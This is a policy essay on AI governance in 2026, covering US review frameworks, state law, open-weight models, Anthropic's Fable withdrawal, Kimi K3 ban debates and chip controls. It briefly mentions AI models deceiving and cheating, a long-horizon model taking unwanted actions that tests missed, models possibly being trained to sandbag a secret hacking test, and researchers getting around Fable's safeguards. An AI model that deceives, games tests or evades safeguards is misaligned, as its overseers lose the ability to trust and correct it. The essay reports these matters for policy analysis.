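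A startup with customers in many countries has to find out which rules apply to it before it can comply with them. It may have to pay a lawyer for this even if it turns out to be exempt almost everywhere.

### Washington's unpublished framework

The US federal government has mostly avoided binding rules. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

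The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud when criminals use AI to break into computers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and Trump declined to sign it because he worried it would hurt innovation. The firm questions how voluntary the arrangement will be, since the government could use the review to obtain concessions.

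Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies three days later, but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later.

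Excluding open models leaves out the releases where a check beforehand would help most, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. It also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington, though a voluntary American scheme would hardly have bound Chinese companies anyway. The exclusion is easier to justify for small American developers, since few of their models come close to the best at hacking.

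Not all of those developers welcome it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

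The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about the exemption. The government has good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on it. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for choosing trusted partners. A growing startup that cannot read the rules cannot tell when they will start to apply to it, while the companies at the August meeting can plan their releases around them.

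On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further set of voluntary commitments with Trump. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. SpaceX's inclusion brings in xAI. It is too early to know what the auditors will examine or whether anyone outside will see their findings. No small startup signed, so the accord changes nothing directly for most of the companies that bring generative AI to the public.

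### Attempts to override state law

Because there is so little federal law on AI, the states have written most of the binding American rules, and the Trump administration wants fewer of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

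An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so companies must still obey the state laws in the meantime. The order of June 2026 did not mention the subject. The December order exempts child safety from the national law it proposes, which makes SB 243 a less likely target than SB 53.

Startups have good reason to want uniform rules, since a company with two employees cannot keep up with 50 state legislatures. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add little to that burden, because both exempt nearly all startups and New York deliberately copied California's thresholds. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national standard that did little, it would mainly benefit the few large developers that these two laws cover.

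### Courts and deepfake laws

Courts can also strike down state laws. In September 2024 California enacted one law banning certain deceptive deepfakes about elections and another requiring large platforms to remove or label them. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the ban about two weeks after the governor signed it, and in August 2025 he struck down both laws. He found that the ban violated the constitutional protection of free speech, and that the duty on platforms conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

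Political speech gets the strongest protection in American law, and a fake video of a politician may be satire. Laws against sharing intimate images without consent have held up better in court. In 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld that state's ban. That case concerned real images, and courts have ruled less often on generated ones. Strahler's conviction under the Take It Down Act did not settle whether the Act is constitutional, because he pleaded guilty.

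The next test may come from Minnesota as well. The state has banned nudification technology itself instead of waiting for a victim to complain, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns Grok's images but argues that the ban is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The court may disagree, but if Masnick is right, Minnesota will have to start again with a narrower law while the tools remain available.

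## Is fast public release worth its risks?

People who argue about fast release often have different releases in mind. A company can withdraw an app but not published weights, and a model that generates product photos can do far less damage than one that can attack a hospital's network. But people also disagree about facts, such as whether testing can replace real use and whether one company's caution changes anything when others will soon match its model.

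### Learning from real use

Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of gradually better systems, watches what people do with each, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict every way that people will use or abuse a product.

OpenAI also argued, in an earlier essay, that a gradual transition to very advanced AI is better than a sudden one, because people can experience the technology and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". ChatGPT's release lends this some support. European lawmakers had drafted provisions on general-purpose AI before it appeared, but they wrote much more detailed rules in the year that followed.

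OpenAI once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cites the decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example. The company now expects steady progress, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

This approach still allows for delay. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. The company says it may limit some future models to trusted users, and that anyone who publishes a model's weights should first consider how a malicious person could modify them.

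Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the company puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because its reasoning favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If much of the evidence of danger comes from use, as OpenAI itself says, incontrovertible evidence will rarely exist before a release. Brundage, who took part in GPT-2's staged release, regards it as an early case of iterative deployment and thinks OpenAI should not now treat it as excessively cautious.

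### Innovation without prior permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to making innovators ask for approval at all, a view he calls "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as a "mother, may I" approach to policy.

Thierer (2025) told Congress that America's philosophy is "try-first", while Europe's is "regulate-first" and treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". His main evidence is the internet, which Congress mostly left alone in the 1990s and American companies came to dominate. That comparison is suggestive at best, since regulation alone probably doesn't explain why Europe's technology companies are smaller. Europe also has less venture capital and a market split by language.

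Thierer's position is less extreme than the slogan. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes an exception for technologies that pose "a concrete, near-term threat". He also wants federal agencies to oversee the safety of frontier models and states to punish harmful uses of AI after they happen.

The threat of punishment after harm occurs gives a company enough reason to be careful only if it can pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a startup worth $5 million has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the startup cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

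Investors and startups often add that heavy rules protect large companies, because filling in a form costs about the same whether a company has five employees or 5,000. Thierer quotes Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about how government works, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Another witness before Congress, Chilson (2025), called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI.

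The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that rules can favour incumbents. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising. This is a reason to exempt small companies or simplify the rules, as many AI laws do, but not to exempt large companies as well.

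### Open weights as a check on power

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, defends open models by pointing to needs that large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that works offline on their phones. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model with its data and training code.

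Krikorian argues that these people own their models. No supplier can raise the price, change how the model behaves or cut off access. This protection exists because a released model cannot be withdrawn, which also makes it impossible to recall a dangerous one.

The case became political in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models. Prior (2026) reported in *Foreign Policy Journal* that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter arguing that American leadership in AI depends on open models. OpenAI had been lobbying for tighter restrictions on open weights, but it joined within days. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon has since published weights of its own.

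Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips if thousands of companies run models themselves. But researchers without such an interest make a similar case. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told reporters that he was "very worried" about losing access to Chinese models, because researchers can study and modify open weights more freely than closed ones. The brain-scan and ControlNet projects built on Stable Diffusion show this benefit is real. Open models also help defenders, since a bank can use one to search its confidential code for flaws without sending the code to another company.

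Open weights are still a limited check on power. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so outsiders can study the finished model but can't fully learn how it was made. Open weights also depend on a few developers, most of them Chinese, who can afford to train such models and can stop publishing them at any time. If they stopped, users would keep the old weights, but these would soon be outdated.

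A ban would also be hard to enforce. A government could punish companies that used Kimi K3 openly, but developers anywhere could already copy and share it, as Feng reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026).

### Restraint with the most capable models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accept that openness has done more good than harm for most software and most AI. But they argue that this may not hold for some highly capable models, and that developers should not publish those, "at least not initially". Maintainers of open-source software can publish a fix when someone finds a flaw, but if a model turns out to help people make weapons, developers can't remove that ability from copies already downloaded. Seger and colleagues think developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, for example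 by giving outside researchers access to the model and the public a say in its development.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They identify three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is released, and abilities spread to others. If all three exist, a government that waits for harm will act too late. They therefore propose safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and enforcement powers that might include licensing.

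In 2023 critics could argue that these dangers were hypothetical. That argument is now much weaker for hacking, because models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. There is still little public evidence of how much models add to the danger from biological weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his mind about slowing down as the evidence changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Studying the dangers of AI agents on the models of that period was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models sometimes deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could study them to learn how to prevent worse behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

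Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five elements of a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block its training, internal use or release.
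- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the period as 60 to 90 days.
- The law would limit how quickly abilities advance across the industry.

These proposals mostly concern what happens inside a few laboratories, often before any product exists, so they would do little about a carelessly released image editor. Amodei also opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

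### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. He argues that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while makers of small custom models cannot.

This is unfair as a description of Amodei's stated aims. His proposals apply to frontier models, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that do not build them. But in October, Sacks said that a draft bill written by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

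Renting enough chips for that costs about $27 million. A well-funded startup can already afford this, and more startups will be able to as chips improve. So Sacks is probably right about a threshold that never changes. Congress could avoid the problem by raising the threshold over time or by testing what a model can do.

Anthropic's position in the market also makes people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition creates a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. A rule that slows every company equally would keep the leader ahead. However, Amodei's November proposals would give the decisive powers to governments and outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying the new law should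 not shield a company from liability, and that states should mostly remain free to go further. A company that only wanted to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for these terms.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei asks for too little. He expects that making very advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause development soon and negotiate an international agreement. Liccardo (2026), in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, also cites competition with China but concludes that slowing down would let China write the rules. Amodei proposes slowing down at home while keeping advanced chips away from Chinese developers, though Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason to doubt how much time that would gain.

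Even OpenAI does not support iterative deployment for every future system. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may surpass humans. OpenAI had earlier written that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

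### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides pay too much attention to the release of models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and people and organisations changing how they work, which takes longest. Factories needed decades to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of all working hours.

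If AI changes society slowly, people have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. An email filter stops a fraudulent message whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote it. Limits on release become harder to enforce as more developers become able to train capable models. If the limits worked, society would depend on a few models, and a flaw in any of them would affect everyone.

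The survey is now old, and ChatGPT alone has since passed 900 million weekly users. A more serious problem is that attackers may benefit from AI before defenders do if large organisations adopt it slowly. A hospital may take two years to approve a new security tool, while a criminal can download a model immediately.

That weakens the case against limits on release, but not the case for resilience. Limits delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and people should build resilience during the delay.

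### Can anyone undo the harm?

The evidence is fairly clear that a company can stop further harm from a model it hosts, but not from one whose weights it has published.

However, stopping a product does not undo the harm it has already done. Grok produced about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. At that rate, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 1.4 million images, but withdrawing Grok afterwards could not make anyone forget the ones they had seen. OpenAI's argument for learning from mistakes is strongest when the mistakes are small, the company notices them quickly and the people affected can recover.

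### Does early use teach what testing cannot?

Real use sometimes reveals problems that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an AI model designed to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, improved its tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. Because the users were employees working under supervision, the episode is good evidence for learning from real use but weak evidence for learning from public release.

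The rarer a problem is, the more users a company needs to find it. If a failure occurs once in N conversations, the company needs about 3N conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, 3,000 people having ten conversations each are enough. For one that occurs once in ten million, the company needs about 30 million conversations, which few limited trials could provide. A small release will therefore reveal common problems, but some rare ones will appear only after a large release. Companies should not rely on a large release to find rare failures that could be catastrophic.

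Most of the best-documented harms could have been discovered without mass use. Character.AI best supports OpenAI's position, because a short test would have missed the harm, but a long trial with a limited group of adults would still have taught the company a lot. The evidence favours releasing a product early to a small, closely monitored group over launching it to everyone immediately.

### Does one company's delay achieve anything?

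In September, David Sacks argued that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true, and Anthropic has slowed down. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future models, and it moved the training of its next model from November to January.

Delaying a release protects the public until the delay ends or somebody else offers the same ability, whichever comes first. OpenAI took nine months to release the full GPT-2 model, but two students published an equivalent after six. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this delayed access to the ability by almost no time, because an open model with similar scores on the same test was already available. The restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, gave defenders about seven months.

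It can be worthwhile for one company to delay a release if it is well ahead of its competitors and someone uses the extra time. Delaying a model that resembles several others achieves little. Amodei concedes that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, which is why he wants a law.

Amodei admits that a leading company that tries to set a good example also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the harm from this outweighs the benefit, because rivals copy the company's speed as well as its safety practices, which he considers inadequate. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so the question remains unsettled.

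### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Computer security experts have long argued that publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because it lets people fix the flaws. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that this may not carry over to AI. The balance depends on whether an effective defence exists and how quickly people can put it in place.

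The evidence on hacking is mixed. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who maintain the software, particularly if they get it first. But GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks before users had installed them. Defenders therefore seem to do best when they have a head start and can update their systems quickly. Old hospital equipment and industrial machinery often can't be updated quickly, so their owners may be worse off even if software companies benefit.

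In biology, defence is much slower. Regulators first authorised a well-tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. A model that helped design both viruses and vaccines would help defenders less than attackers, because a vaccine also needs trials, factories and distribution.

There is hardly any defence against fake sexual images to improve. A detector can prove that a picture is fake, but the woman in it may suffer even if everybody knows it is fake.

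### Why an image app and a hacking model need different answers

The same four questions lead to different conclusions for different products:

| Question | Image app on the company's servers | Open weights with strong hacking ability | Open weights with strong biological ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer stop further harm? | Yes | No, but others can repair software | No, and an outbreak could spread by itself |
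| Is public use needed to find the dangers? | Rarely, since a small trial reveals most of them | Partly, but vetted defenders can do much of the testing | No, since waiting for misuse would be reckless |
| Does one company's delay help? | Little, if similar apps exist | Yes, if it is ahead and defenders use the time | Yes, though building defences may take years |
| Who gains more? | Mostly ordinary users, though victims of abuse have little defence | Unclear, depends on who gets access first and how fast they update | Probably attackers, at least at first |

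Releasing the image app early is usually reasonable if the company tests for obvious abuse, starts with a few thousand users and responds to complaints. Requiring a regulator's approval would cost a small startup a lot and prevent little further abuse. But if the company publishes the model's weights, it can no longer block requests, so it should remove sexual images from the training data before the first release. Stability did this only for version 2.

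The evidence supports giving defenders access to a strong hacking model first. Publishing the weights may make sense later, once other open models have the same ability or the most important software has been fixed.

The risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon is the hardest to judge from evidence. In the 2024 RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams planned imaginary attacks with or without a language model, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Those models are now several generations old. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Being unable to rule out a risk is weaker than having evidence of it, but the possible harm is so large, and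 publishing weights so hard to undo, that the burden of proof should fall on the developer who wants to publish.

Many models have both dangerous and useful abilities, so withholding a general model because of the information it can give about viruses also withholds its help with translation, programming and medical research. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer can weaken one dangerous ability while keeping most of the model's other abilities, though the model remained good at hacking.

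## Which controls still work when models spread within months?

Agreeing that a model is too dangerous to spread freely only helps if somebody can stop it from spreading. In 2026 the US government forced a closed model off the market, debated restrictions on an open-weight one and tightened its controls on chips. Companies gave defenders early access to dangerous models and wrote their own rules for publishing weights. Each of these measures reached only some users, and most delayed a dangerous ability by weeks or months.

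### Withdrawing a closed model

A company that hosts its model can switch it off for everyone within hours, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On the afternoon of 12 June it received a US government export control order that barred every foreign national from both models, even those living in the United States and working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody that evening.

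The government issued the order after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, because several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do what the researchers had got Fable to do. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics thought the company had invited the order by describing the underlying model as too dangerous for general release.

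On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again from 1 July. In return, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable harder to use for defensive security work.

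The shutdown shows that withdrawing a model is fast and complete, but crude. The order was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant for, although they could apparently keep using the older Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. At the end of June, partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, the order kept very little from attackers during those 19 days.

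A small startup can switch off a hosted model just as easily. A startup that rents its model can lose its product when a government acts against its supplier. Few companies can have depended on Fable after three days, but the same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have stopped many other companies' products at once.

### Did rivals move in?

Several reports claimed that Chinese competitors took Anthropic's customers during the shutdown. The most detailed is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Over the same period, Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

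Its figures support a weaker conclusion. Many developers were trying out Fable in the week of 9 June, when it launched. Compared with the week before, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew by about a third over the month, so Anthropic handled roughly 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion before the launch. Between the launch week and the end of June, Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share, while the Chinese company MiniMax lost 4.3. GLM therefore seems to have gained at least as much from other open models as from Anthropic. The daily figures in the same analysis also imply that GLM's earlier share was nearly 2%, not zero.

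Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the shutdown. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the company's shares rose by more than 30% in one day and that it took advantage of the shutdown by advertising its model as one that nobody could take away. But a good, cheap model would have gained users anyway, and Gordon also notes that Chinese companies had made the four most used models on OpenRouter in the previous week, most of which fell before the shutdown.

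Rivals gained, though probably less than the headlines suggested. The longer-term damage may be greater. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected foreign companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. If customers see a control as unpredictable, it can drive them towards models that no government can withdraw.

### The debate over banning Kimi K3

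Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days the model existed only on servers that Moonshot or its partners controlled, but Moonshot is in Beijing and had no reason to obey an American order. The US government could only restrict what people in the United States did with the model.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures against Chinese AI that Trump administration officials discussed in 2025, then dropped because others in the administration feared they would harm innovation. Kimi K3 revived the discussion, and members of Congress later added a narrower option.

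| Measure | Whom it would mainly affect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Put the developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies | American suppliers and business partners | Dropped in 2025, threatened again in July 2026 |
| Official warning against Chinese models | American companies worried about security | Dropped in 2025 |
| Make hosts guarantee a model's security and pay for breaches | American hosting companies | Dropped in 2025 |
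| Use powers over supply chains | American businesses using the models | Drafted and dropped in 2025 |
| Forbid federal agencies to buy or use the models | Agencies and their contractors | Bills pending in October 2026 |

A general ban became unlikely a week after the launch, when the White House defended open-weight models as a category but accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The federal review framework finished in August stated that it did not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had not listed any company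 over distillation and Americans could still use Chinese models commercially.

There were several reasons to hold back, and it is unclear which mattered most. A ban would have raised costs for American companies such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which was switching to Chinese models to save money (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks argued that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to remove their competition. An Axios source said these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months, though Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he had not discussed one with the administration. The security case for a ban also weakened on 23 July, when British and American testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

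Relations with China probably mattered too. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held the decision back to avoid friction with Beijing.

Axios describes an Entity List listing as a way to cut off American access without a licence, but Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing would not have done so. The company has been on the list since January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and American developers were using its GLM models heavily in June 2026. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, and does not obviously stop someone from downloading files the company has already published. A listing might still deter a bank with a cautious legal department, but it would hardly affect a hobbyist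 or a criminal.

The purchasing bills are easier to enforce because the government controls its own contracts. One of them, the China FIREWALL Act, would also bar agencies from buying software built on a restricted model, according to Zhou. The Senate's defence bill covers models fine-tuned or distilled from restricted ones. Either could force an American startup that adapts Kimi or GLM to choose between that model and government customers. But an agency would need to identify the model behind a product. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for tracing an altered model to its original, but note that a determined person can defeat them.

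Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing models from any country onto the American market if they pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. This approach is fairer than a ban based on nationality, and it would give foreign developers a reason to test. But the rule would bind only companies that do business openly, and someone who runs a model at home after it has failed the tests would be as hard to detect as before.

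### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, so nearly everyone who uses it depends on a hosting company. A government can put pressure on that company even if it cannot reach the developer. Governments therefore have more influence over who uses the largest open models than over who uses small image generators, which run on a home computer. With small models, governments have to put pressure on the websites that distribute them, the stores that list apps built on them and the firms that process payments.

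Payment firms can act quickly. Civitai, a website where people share image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. It had hosted many of the add-ons people used to make sexual deepfakes. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Researchers had counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models that spring, so the copies were probably a minority of the banned models. They were also harder to find because the uploaders had removed the real people's names.

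App stores remove products but sometimes let them back in. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them, then readmitted two after the developers submitted new versions. Three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok, but neither did. A company with hundreds of millions of users has much more bargaining power than a small developer, whose app a store can remove in an afternoon.

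Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. They restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. The blocks seem to have worked as bargaining tools, though people could get around them with a VPN.

Some services never recover. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, closed in May 2025 after a technical supplier stopped serving it and it lost data, and its operators said they would not relaunch it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and within a year ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. But others remained, and the FTC warned a dozen in May 2026.

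These websites often share suppliers. The publication Indicator examined 85 of them in 2025 and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery. The two companies could therefore have disrupted most of this market by refusing to serve such sites. The sites could move to a less scrupulous host, but would have to move again each time a host dropped them.

The best measurements of what happens after police seize websites come from another trade, "booter" services, which charge customers to attack websites by flooding them with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examines two waves of seizures. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave, in December 2022, came back, typically within a day. All of those seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days, but the returning sites in both waves had lost 80 to 90% of their visitors. The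 first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but the effect lasted only about six weeks.

Like booters, nudify websites depend on casual customers who find them through searches and advertisements, so seizures might reduce their traffic as they did for booters. Seizures would do less against open-weight models, because a person who has downloaded an image model no longer needs the website, whereas a booter's customer needs the service for every attack.

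### Limiting chips and copying

Governments and leading companies can also try to slow the next model. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that restricts the use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that such uses now need a licence, as do many shipments of advanced chips to five more countries. One of them is Thailand, where the White House says Moonshot used restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from renting access abroad to chips they may not import.

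The rule is too new to judge. Earlier chip controls did not keep Z.ai from the top of the open-weight rankings. Its Entity List designation cut it off from Nvidia's H100, but Tom's Hardware reports that it trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips instead. The controls may still have slowed Z.ai by denying it better hardware. Either way, chip limits constrain companies that need thousands of chips and will not affect a startup that fine-tunes a published model on eight.

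Anthropic has made its models harder to distil. In October it reported that new restrictions and detection systems had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99%. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that the measures cost Anthropic revenue and risk disrupting legitimate customers. The measures will protect the frontier only if other closed providers adopt them too, because copiers can otherwise collect answers from those providers' models. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared the same month, too soon for the measures to have affected much of its training.

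### Giving defenders a head start

If a dangerous AI ability will spread anyway, people can use the time before it does to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues for this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so permanently preventing its spread would require ever more intrusive control over computers and the people who use them. Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments and companies to use it to strengthen defences, starting when an ability first appears at the frontier.

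Anthropic's Project Glasswing put this into practice. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. According to Gordon, institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access. The general public did not get access. Open-weight models took about seven months to reach a similar level in simulated attacks.

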